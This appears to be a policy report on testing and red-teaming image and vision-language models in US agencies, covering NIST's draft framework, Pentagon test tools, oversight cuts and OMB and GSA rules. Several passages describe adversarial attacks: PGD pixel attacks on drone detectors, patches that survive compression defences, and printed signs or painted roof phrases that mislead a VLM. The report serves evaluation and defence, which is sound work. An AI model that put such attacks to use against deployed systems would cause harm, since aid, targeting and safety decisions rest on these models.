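An agency still has to work out what a leaderboard score means for its own purposes. NIST addressed this problem in a draft, AI 200-2, released on 7 August 2026 and open to comments until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents the draft as a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In a TEVV-Athlon, a system goes through several events that produce data on the qualities the organisation wants to measure. The method covers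 multimodal models, including VLMs, and organisations can use it as needed.

Marks (2026) describes the stages from a risk consultant's viewpoint in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. Evaluators first set out their objectives and organise the work around them. They then define the measures and build the tests, apply them, and finally interpret and question the results. For example, a dispatch centre might aim to spot fires quickly without overwhelming its staff. It could then measure false alarms on its own cameras, test doctored scenes and run a trial with real dispatchers. In the last stage, it would ask which conditions those tests had left out, such as fog or night.

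According to Marks, the draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. NIST cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being useful once people make it a target, and recommends combining several methods, including real-world tests, rather than relying on benchmarks alone. Sealing protects AITE against training on the answers, the crudest form of this problem. But NIST has published the format of its tasks, so a supplier could still tune a model to answer yes-or-no questions about three frames without making it better at monitoring a live camera feed.

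The draft's flexibility is also a risk, because an organisation that sets its own objectives could leave out attacks altogether and still complete all four stages. Marks proposes four questions for anyone relying on an evaluation: what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measures, what assumptions or limits affected the results, and what they didn't test. NIST doesn't require these questions, but an agency could write a contract that requires the supplier to answer them for any score it quotes.

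## Testing and red-teaming of military image analysis in the United States

NIST's sealed tests leave out hostile inputs, so agencies need other ways to test how those inputs affect a model. The US Defense Department funds free software that adds fog, rain and calculated attacks to images, and it has a long-standing office that checks weapons under field conditions. It also largely sets its own standards, because civilian federal AI rules exclude national security systems. Its published tools are for classifiers, which give a whole image one label, and detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find. These are simpler than VLMs, but the department now also uses commercial models that accept images, and the same offices have to decide how to test them.

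### Developmental tests, operational tests and accreditation

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification while engineers are still building it. A detector's specification might require it to find 90% of the trucks in clear daylight photographs. In operational testing, the system's ordinary users try the finished version in realistic conditions. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes the purpose of operational testing as finding out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets technical specifications. A detector that finds 90% of trucks could still fail an operational test if it raised so many false alerts that analysts stopped looking at them.

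The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the military and the intelligence services, runs an accreditation pilot for models. Accreditation evaluates the method and robustness of a programme's development and test procedures (NGA, 2024). An accreditor might ask, for example, whether the test photographs came from the same flights as the training photographs, which would make the scores too high. Accredited models still need field tests, because a sound process can produce a model that fails over unfamiliar terrain.

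### The JATIC tools

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a suite of test software from the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*, the office's call for suppliers covered only image classification and object detection. Contractors write the tools to a shared format called MAITE, so a tester can swap the model, the images or the attack without rewriting the rest.

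CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists a tool that looks for mislabelled test images and another that turns results into PowerPoint reports. OpenTeams, which publishes a guide to the suite, also lists tools for checking datasets. The last column of the table below is an estimate of what each tool could do for a VLM, since the guides don't cover VLMs.

| Tool | What it does | Documented use | Possible use with a VLM |
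|---|---|---|---|
| DataEval | Finds duplicates, biases and differences between training and field data | Image datasets | Checking the test pictures |
| NRTK | Adds haze, rain, blur and sensor noise | Classifiers and detectors | Making degraded pictures, with new scoring for written answers |
| HEART | Runs calculated attacks and simple defences | Classifiers and detectors | Little without new attack code |

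NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* describes black-box testing, so NRTK's images could be given to almost any model. A VLM's answers are harder to score than a detector's, because software can compare the exact positions of a detector's boxes, but someone has to decide whether an answer like "several vehicles near the treeline" is right. None of these tools is designed to test how models respond to printed instructions or jailbreaks.

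Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command has already used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the department also planned to put commercial models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. A JATIC test of the detector in such a system would leave the conversational model untested.

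### One detector in 30 levels of haze

*How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, by RichardWebster and Veenhuis, works through a test with NRTK, which their company, Kitware, develops. In the example, a hypothetical tester must decide whether an object detector is fit for use on a drone. The test runs a small version of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, on a picture from VisDrone, a public collection of aerial photographs. On the clear picture, YOLO found 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle.

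They then added haze at 30 evenly spaced levels, from a factor of 0 to 2.7, and compared the boxes at each level with those from the clear picture. A box counted as correct if it had the right label and an overlap score of at least 0.5. The overall score was mean average precision, or mAP:

$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\;\frac{1}{11}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}} p_c(r)$$

Here $C$ is the number of object types, and $p_c(r)$ is the highest precision (the share of boxes that are correct) that the detector reaches while finding at least a share $r$ of the objects of type $c$. Before the full run, the engineers tested a haze factor of 0 and got an mAP of exactly 1. This simple check catches many software mistakes.

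The mAP fell almost linearly as the factor increased, reaching zero at about 2.5. The detector began missing small objects at much lower factors than medium-sized ones. RichardWebster and Veenhuis suggest reporting that the detector handles light haze, loses small and distant objects at a factor of about 1.0, and needs further work for use above 1.5.

One photograph can't support that conclusion, and they tell testers to use a more representative set. With so few objects, the averaging also skews the score. Each of the four types contributes a quarter, so losing the only motorcycle lowers the score as much as losing all 15 cars. A real test needs reference boxes drawn by people, because the reference here is YOLO's own output on the clear picture, and a truck that it missed there never counts as an error.

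Another problem is that a haze factor isn't a weather report. In the usual model of haze, the picture becomes

$$I' = I\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $I$ is the clear picture, $A$ is the colour of the haze, $\beta$ is its thickness and $d$ is the distance to the scene. If NRTK's factor corresponds to $\beta d$, a factor of 1.0 leaves 37% of the contrast. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 2% is left, which happens when $\beta d$ is about 3.9. A factor of 1.0 would then mean visibility of about 2 kilometres if the scene is 500 metres away, but only 390 metres if it is 100 metres away. The first is mist and the second is thick fog. An operator would need the limit in metres of visibility at a stated height.

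RichardWebster and Veenhuis also say that distant objects were lost early because a depth map made the haze thicker towards the horizon. Their published code never passes a depth map to the haze function, so the haze was probably even and the distant objects were lost because they were small. The mistake is minor, but it shows why a second person should be able to rerun a test.

They repeated the exercise with up to 275 simulated water drops on the lens. The curve was more erratic because a drop does more damage in some places than in others. They advise repeating such tests with several random arrangements of drops.

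### Adding a calculated attack

The natural next step is to attack the same detector on the same pictures. HEART, a selection of methods from the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox library of attacks and defences, has a published example of such an attack. The example uses a different detector, DETR, so its scores aren't directly comparable with YOLO's scores in haze, but the same procedure can be used on YOLO. The example, *DoD Tutorial*, where DoD stands for "drone object detection", runs a white-box PGD attack on aerial photographs. The detector's mAP was 0.085 under attack and rose to 0.274 when the attacked pictures were first compressed as low-quality JPEG files.

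The attack was weaker than the name PGD suggests. Amelia limited pixel changes to 0.03 but ran only one step of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. Single-step PGD is the same as FGSM, an older method that the 2019 robustness checklist warned testers not to rely on alone. The detector's result of 0.085 is already poor, and a stronger attack would probably lower it further.

The figure for the defence is less trustworthy. Amelia calculated the attack on the undefended detector because the software couldn't trace gradients through the compression. An attacker who expected compression could plan for it. The tutorial illustrates this by adding a visible patch, which compression is less likely to remove, to one photograph, and concludes that the patch worked. But it reports no score for the patch. The published code draws the boxes DETR found before the patch was added, and never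 runs the patched photograph through the compression. The general lesson about adaptive attacks is well supported elsewhere, but this example is not good evidence for it.

To get a usable result, a tester would run one detector on a few hundred labelled photographs in four versions: clear, hazy, attacked, and altered by random noise of the same size as the attack. Comparing the last two would show how much of the damage comes from the attack's calculated pattern rather than the size of the change. The PGD attack would also require white-box access, which is often hard to get. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) describes military testers who have to verify a supplier's claims without seeing the model or its training data, and argues that deployment is outpacing validation. Kitware sells work in this area, but civilian agencies face the same difficulty.

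### From GARD to SABER

Military research on attacks against image models began before JATIC. DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, started the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. GARD looked for defences that would work against many kinds of attack, and it helped fund the toolbox that HEART now draws on. Its main legacy is software for testing models, mostly under laboratory conditions.

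Its successor in this area, the SABER programme, is about whole systems in the field. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* explains that researchers had usually tested attacks in much cleaner conditions than a battlefield, so "the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown". An attack that works in the laboratory may fail in dust and poor light, but several modest weaknesses may add up to a serious one. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine such weaknesses.

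DARPA's SABER program plans to form one red team from several contractors and have it test real equipment in repeated exercises. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists an experimental ground vehicle and a drone as the systems under test, each with more than one type of sensor. The red team would receive different amounts of information about a system in different trials. This is a good design because comparing the trials would show how much protection secrecy provides. An agency could copy it by giving one group of testers only the public product and another group the system's prompts and documents.

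DARPA has published SABER's aims and plans but apparently no results from the exercises. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account could help an enemy. But DARPA could release the number of trials, the level of access and the general types of failure. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether laboratory attacks overstate or understate the danger in the field.

### NGA's accreditation pilot

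NGA announced its pilot, Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM, in late summer 2024. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, presented it to reporters as a new government standard for the robustness and reliability of image models (DefenseScoop, 2024). NGA's work often supports targeting (Federal News Network, *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition*, 2024), so a wrong label could contribute to an attack on the wrong building.

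The pilot's pass marks and the names of any models that have passed or failed don't appear to be public. NGA lists AGAIM among the duties of its chief AI officer, Mark Munsell, who also recommends new AI projects and runs the directorate for data and digital innovation. Having the same official promote AI and oversee its accreditation may speed up repairs, because he can order a fix when he learns of a fault. But it also gives him a reason to prefer good results. An outside check on a sample of the accreditations would make them more credible.

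### The cuts at the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed. The office oversees the military's field tests and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant work that went beyond what the law requires and slowed the delivery of weapons. He also ended the office's contractor support, at least for the first 60 days, and put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

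In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
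| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources disagree about how large the Pentagon's testing office was before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians, while an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, posted by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO and gives 126 posts. The initial cut was therefore between 63% and 76%. By January 2026 the office had regained 15 posts, about a quarter of the 59 lost in GAO's table. By then the cyber team, whose work is closest to red-teaming AI, was nearly back to its old size.

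The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons, according to GAO. Even so, the load rose from about 3.7 programmes per post to 4.7, excluding the front office and the unassigned post. The lawmakers quote GAO's finding that staff had to cover more programmes, subjects they didn't know well, or both, and that this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also quote staff who lost access to a central store of test data for about two months.

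This is evidence of a weaker check, though GAO's finding is about risk and doesn't identify a faulty weapon that testing missed. The department's case would be stronger if it published the internal review. The lawmakers write that, by May 2026, the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts. They also complain that the office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website by the end of July, so outsiders lost the easiest way to see whether testing quality had changed.

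### Fielding new models within 30 days

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that sharpened the conflict between speed and testing. The strategy (Department of War, 2026; the Defense Department has used this second name since September 2025) directs CDAO to have the latest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its users intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth described delays from testing as operational risks in themselves.

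This argument has some merit. If a supplier replaces a model every two months, the results of a three-month test will always apply to an old version. The tests on scanned documents also suggested that newer models are sometimes safer against plain instructions in an image. But adaptive attacks on the same documents still often worked, and a 30-day limit leaves little time to run such an attack and fix the weaknesses it exposes.

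The strategy proposes to learn from field use, with feedback from operators within days. This should reveal slow software and awkward interfaces, but it is a poor way to find attacks, because an attack may give the operator a plausible wrong answer and no reason to complain. The strategy measures success by speed of deployment, use and effect on missions, but not by resistance to attack.

Automated testing could settle part of the dispute. Within a day, the department could test each new version on a fixed set of images that are hazy, doctored or altered by adversarial attacks, then withhold it only from the uses in which it did worse than the old one. Trials with operators take longer and would have to continue after release, perhaps with the old model still in place for the most dangerous work.

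The board can't waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. But the requirement covers only programmes above certain costs and others that officials choose to add. A commercial VLM that the department rents by subscription probably isn't covered unless it is part of a larger weapon. Even among the department's fast-track prototypes, only 15 of about 110 were on the test office's list in February 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter.

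Independence within CDAO has also weakened. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the department moved CDAO under the research and engineering chief, with the stated aim of driving adoption. CDAO therefore supplies the test tools while under orders to deliver models quickly, and its superior, who also runs the board that removes barriers, can waive the rules that slow it down.

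Understaffing adds to the problem. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports GAO's finding that CDAO's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean operationally effective AI. On that view, good testing helps the military win the AI race, since troops won't rely on a model whose limits they don't know.

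### What Congress has required

Congress has ordered a common method for assessing the department's models, though on a much slower timetable. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires a team led by CDAO to finish an assessment framework by June 2027. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by January 2028, two years after Hegseth set the 30-day target. The framework must cover performance, documentation, test procedures and security, and include a way to accept other agencies' assessments. A good result in NIST's sealed tests could therefore count, although those tests do not cover attacks.

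The law doesn't mention red-teaming or adversarial evaluation by name. It also doesn't guarantee the operational test office a place on the team, whose required members come mainly from the offices that buy and run technology. The definition of a major system covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could exclude a specialist tool that helps 200 analysts choose targets from aerial pictures. A widely used system for scheduling meetings might qualify if a breach would do serious harm.

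Two other sections of the same law partly fill this gap. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) called for a security policy for the department's AI within 180 days. According to Lawfare, another section requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards based on risk, which should apply to NGA.

A Senate bill from October 2026 would require new reports on commercial models in military use and offer voluntary guidance to large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The House defence bill, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on the test office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and a repository for test data, all subjects of complaints about the 2025 cuts. An earlier subcommittee draft,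 the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models rapidly.

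## The US federal rule on testing before deployment

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21, already requires civilian agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The rule covers every kind of AI and has no separate provisions for VLMs, so each agency has to decide what counts as adequate testing for them. Congress gave the military until June 2027 to agree on a method for assessing AI models.

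### Which systems the rule covers

The duty to test applies only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on people's rights, health or safety, on their access to things like housing and public services, or on infrastructure and other important assets. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

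OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes are high-impact. One is patient diagnosis, which would cover a VLM that describes cancer scans. The category for the movement of vehicles and aircraft would cover a drone that picks its own landing site, and the one for decisions on benefits would cover a chatbot that reads payslips to tell people whether they qualify. The list also includes emergency services, weapon detection and police use of facial recognition.

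This presumption is weaker than it looks. It applies only when AI is already a principal basis for a decision, a term M-25-21 doesn't define. It therefore settles whether the decision is important enough, but not whether the AI contributed enough to it. An agency can also overcome the presumption by sending a written explanation to its chief AI officer, whose job includes both promoting and overseeing AI. OMB sees the explanation only if it asks. Agencies are supposed to publish a summary each time they overcome the presumption, but OMB's later reporting guidance covers only the publication of waivers.

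### The duty to test

OMB sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a way to appeal, and feedback from users and the public. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it.

The tests and the plans for reducing risk must "reflect expected real-world outcomes". OMB sets no minimum number of tests and no pass mark. It doesn't mention red-teaming or require any test in which someone tries to make the system fail, although its list of factors that create risk includes people deliberately causing AI to misclassify an input. An agency could reasonably conclude that it should test for attacks wherever people stand to gain from them, but it could also comply by testing only ordinary photographs.

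Leaving out a pass mark makes sense because the memorandum covers translation, benefit fraud and moving vehicles, and no single error rate would suit them all. But OMB could have told each agency to choose a pass mark before testing and publish it. Without that requirement, an agency can look at the results first and then decide that they are good enough.

Many agencies only rent their models, so OMB requires those without access to the code, model or data to test some other way, such as by querying the service and observing its answers, or by giving test data to the vendor and getting results back. Querying the service is an ordinary black-box test that the agency controls. Handing over the data is weaker, because the vendor could run the test several times and report the best result, or train on the pictures. M-25-21 encourages agencies to check that vendors haven't trained on test data,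 but doesn't explain how. An agency could reduce the problem by sending the pictures without the correct answers and scoring the results itself.

The independent review is also limited. Someone inside the agency who took no part in development reviews the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see any comments before signing. The assessment must summarize the test data but need not include the scores, so the reviewer may never see how well the model performed. When an agency buys a finished model, few of its staff helped develop it, so even the manager who chose the product could arguably be the reviewer. OMB also encourages agencies to let the official responsible for the mission's results accept the risk. That official best understands the effects of a delay but also has the most to gain from a launch.

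### A model that sorts flood photographs

Suppose an agency photographs 100,000 homes from the air after a flood, and a rented VLM labels each one "flooded" or "not flooded". If the agency immediately pays everyone whose home is labeled "flooded" and makes everyone else apply, the label is clearly a principal basis for deciding who gets aid. If the labels only set the order in which inspectors visit, and inspectors visit every home, the agency could argue that the inspectors' findings are the principal basis instead. That argument fails if the inspectors run out of time before they finish the list, because the labels will have determined which homes get no visit.

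The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, has read the rule narrowly. In August 2026, it told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, even though hiring is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). An aid agency could apply the same reasoning to a model it describes as supporting its inspectors.

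The human contribution can also shrink after the agency has classified the system. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. If the flood agency lost half its inspectors and the rest began to approve labels without checking them, the model would become the principal basis for decisions even if the software stayed the same.

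If the rule does apply, the agency's file might look like this.

| Practice | What the flood file could contain | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Results on photographs of homes that inspectors have visited | The number of homes, the pass mark and any attacks |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data, costs, effects on households, the reviewer's comments and a signature | Whether to include test scores |
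| Monitoring | Visits to a random sample of homes labelled "not flooded" | How many visits, and how often |
| Operator training | Practice on photographs that the model mislabelled | What score an operator needs |
| Human oversight | A rule that sends unclear photographs to an inspector | How long the inspector has for each one |
| Appeals | A phone line and a fresh look by a person | Whether households learn that a model was involved |
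| Feedback | Comments from inspectors and residents | How far the agency must act on them |

### How many photographs are enough

Without a number from OMB, the agency has to work one out. Suppose it tests $n$ photographs chosen at random and the model gets every one right. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a perfect result would be $(1-p)^n$. The agency can rule out that error rate with 95% confidence once the chance is 5% or less, which means

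$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Error rate to rule out | Photographs needed, with no errors | Errors still possible in 100,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Up to 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Up to 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | Up to 10 |

A test of 300 photographs without an error therefore supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, but that could mean up to 1,000 wrong labels across the flood zone. If the model makes one mistake in the test, the agency needs 473 photographs to support the same claim.

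The calculation also treats missing a flooded home, which may leave a family without help, the same as paying for a dry one, which wastes money. If only 5% of homes flooded, a random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. Even if the model classified all 15 correctly, the test would rule out only miss rates above 18%, so the model could still miss up to about 900 of the 5,000 flooded homes. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the agency would need to test 299 flooded homes and find no misses. It would also need a separate set of dry homes.

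The photographs must also resemble those the model will process in use. Three hundred pictures from one sunny flight over one town share the same light, roofs and water, so they provide much less evidence than 300 pictures from different places and days. An agency that has tested its model only on river floods in Iowa doesn't know how well it will work after a storm surge in Florida.

### Why the numbers don't cover an attacker

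Random testing estimates the average error rate,

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x) \ne y\big]$$

where $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct label and $D$ is the mix of photographs that the agency expects. An attacker doesn't draw from $D$. The attacker needs only one kind of picture that makes the model fail, and can then use it again and again.

For example, the model might label any home "flooded" if a certain phrase appears on its roof. If one home in 10,000 had the phrase by chance, a random test of 300 photographs would have a 3% chance of including it. But a homeowner who discovered the phrase could paint it on a dry roof and claim the money. If 500 neighbours did the same, the model would make at least 500 errors that no one could have predicted from the test results. In the CHAI experiments, printed signs led GPT-4o to choose dangerous rooftops, although newer models may be harder to fool.

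Adding 300 attacks to the test wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the attacks testers think of are not a random sample of those people will try. Testers can only report what they attempted, how often, and with what knowledge of the system. In the flood example, residents can alter their roofs and gardens but not the image files from the agency's aircraft, so testers should try painted words, signs and tarpaulins before calculated pixel changes.

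### Who can skip the tests

Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. It still expects agencies to follow the practices where practicable and to let people opt in or out when possible. A pilot of the flood model in one county could affect thousands of households, and it would be hard for them to opt out of aerial photography.

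The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but only with a written finding that following the practice would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That finding would be fairly easy to make during a flood, when every day of testing delays aid. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it each year, and the agency must publish a summary. The agency must also publish how many practices it has waived, even if it keeps the system off the public list.

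Agencies handle waivers differently. According to the National Law Review, NARA's chief AI officer can grant them only in exceptional circumstances. At DHS, a new directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even its bans on certain uses, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. OMB's conditions for waiving the seven practices should still apply at DHS, but this one official can now waive the department's additional safeguards.

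The rule doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system. The seven practices also don't bind the intelligence agencies, although OMB encourages those agencies to follow them. An intelligence agency could therefore skip testing a VLM that the aid agency has to test, even if both use it on photographs of the same town.

### What the 2024 rule required

M-25-21 replaced a March 2024 memorandum that had stricter testing requirements. The older rule already had the phrase "principal basis" and the same fallback for agencies without access to a model. But it also required agencies to test how the AI would work under conditions as close as possible to actual use. It set no numerical pass mark, but an agency was not supposed to use the AI if the results didn't show that it would bring its expected benefits and that the agency had reduced the risks enough.

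The 2024 rule required the independent reviewer to examine both the test results and the impact assessment. The review still took place inside the agency, so neither memorandum required an outside audit.

Neither the 2024 rule nor M-25-21 required red-teaming, but the 2024 rule encouraged agencies to ask for red-teaming results when they bought generative AI. It also called for agencies to monitor and defend their systems against AI-specific attacks. M-25-21 calls more generally for monitoring a system's security once it is in use. The 2024 rule also required agencies to tell people when AI led to a decision against them. The current seven practices provide for appeals but not for this notice, so a household that gets no aid may not know there is an AI decision it can appeal.

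OMB wanted the newer rule to cut paperwork, which is a reasonable aim, and agencies may be more likely to carry out a short list of duties properly. There is little evidence either way, because agencies had to follow the older practices for only four months, from December 2024, before OMB replaced them.

### Compliance since the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices for every high-impact system or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and DHS and the Justice Department were among those lagging (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, FedScoop's summary of the same reporting, lists the Labor and State departments, NASA, Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the General Services Administration (GSA) among those that met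 the requirements. Others reclassified systems or still had work to do, and a few appear to have missed the deadline entirely.

Reclassification may be proper, since an agency may have been too cautious the first time, but it is also the easiest way to comply because it removes the duty to test. By AI Analytics' count, agencies class about 12% of federal AI systems as high-impact, a share that depends partly on how they read "principal basis".

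No government-wide total of waivers seems to be public. M-25-21 doesn't provide for extensions, while the 2024 rule allowed one of up to a year. An agency that wasn't ready in April therefore had to shut the system down, waive a practice, reclassify the system or run it as a pilot. Agencies might have kept more honest records if the memo had allowed a short extension with a public explanation.

The public inventories contain very little information about how agencies test VLMs. OMB's form has no field for the name or version of the model, so nobody can reliably count the VLMs. Agencies answer a multiple-choice question about whether testing has taken place, but the form has no field for the number of tests, the error rate or any attacks. They don't have to answer that question for pilots such as NARA's. Agencies can also report some routine image recognition in bulk, such as software that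 catalogues items in a storeroom.

Agencies were supposed to publish compliance plans by the end of September 2025, but FedScoop found only about 20, and the agencies' progress on high-impact systems varied. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller agencies, including those whose systems matter most to people on low incomes, may struggle to build the safeguards that richer agencies can afford. An office that distributes flood aid could easily be one of these smaller agencies.

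### What agencies can demand from suppliers

M-25-21 binds only agencies, while the EU AI Act also puts duties on suppliers. A US agency's power to test a model it rents therefore depends heavily on its contract. In December 2025, OMB issued another memorandum, on buying large language models. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), agencies may ask a vendor about red-teaming, system prompts and filters, and scores on tests of bias, honesty or accuracy.

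This information could help an agency decide what to test, but vendors can still evaluate their own models. A vendor might honestly report a high accuracy score on written questions, and the flood agency still wouldn't know how well the model interprets a photo of a muddy roof. The agency would need to ask whether the red-teaming included images, how many attempts the testers made, and whether they tested the version on sale. It would then need to run its own tests, but the disclosures alone don't give it the right to do so.

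A contract clause from GSA, which buys products and services for the whole government, goes further. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a change to GSA's own buying rules, with formal rulemaking to follow. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a large language model, a chatbot or a similar product and puts government data into it. A conversational VLM should qualify because it contains a language model. An image classifier that only outputs labels probably doesn't, even if it is used for the same decisions about aid.

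The clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as its users have it, according to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026). The government can therefore test the whole system, not just the model, and the vendor must make its best efforts to provide the tools. An earlier draft from June would have let the government test without warning and keep its benchmarks secret beforehand, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. An agency should keep its test pictures secret in any case, for the same reason NIST does.

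Tests under the clause can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The last phrase seems broad enough to include tests with painted roofs and hidden text. But the clause refers to automated assessments, so a vendor might object to people probing the live service by hand. Agencies that want manual testing should write it into the contract. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. This should make it harder for a vendor to cut off an agency for generating harmful content during a test.

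The same testing power has drawn criticism because it also covers "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. An agency could partly answer this objection by publishing its criteria and keeping the individual test items secret.

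The clause also covers model updates. M-25-21 requires a new assessment after a significant modification, but an agency can't reassess a change it doesn't know about. When a vendor identifies a material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate, the clause requires it to report the change within seven days. As Zava points out, the vendor doesn't have to give notice beforehand, so the flood model could mislabel homes for a week or more before the agency learns of the change.

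When a vendor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The flood agency could run both on the same 299 flooded homes, dry homes and painted roofs. A vendor that resells another company's model may have little control over when the old version is retired. It must pass on the retirement notice within five business days and offer the new version as soon as it can. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI planned to close its evaluation service on the same day, so a buyer that kept its tests there would have had to rebuild them too.

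If the new version performs badly, the government can suspend its use at any time. But Zava warns that for a buyer with no tests of its own, an evaluation window is "just a countdown". An aid office with a few staff and no labelled photographs would lack the data to use its right to test, and might have to rely on models that GSA has tested centrally.

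## The General Services Administration's review of Grok

An office that relies on GSA's central testing needs to know what the tests cover. The best-documented example of this testing is GSA's review of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok accepts images as well as text, but the published accounts of the review describe only tests of written answers. The case therefore mainly shows how a central buyer judges a general AI model, and what such a review can miss about images.

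### From red-teaming to a 42-cent contract

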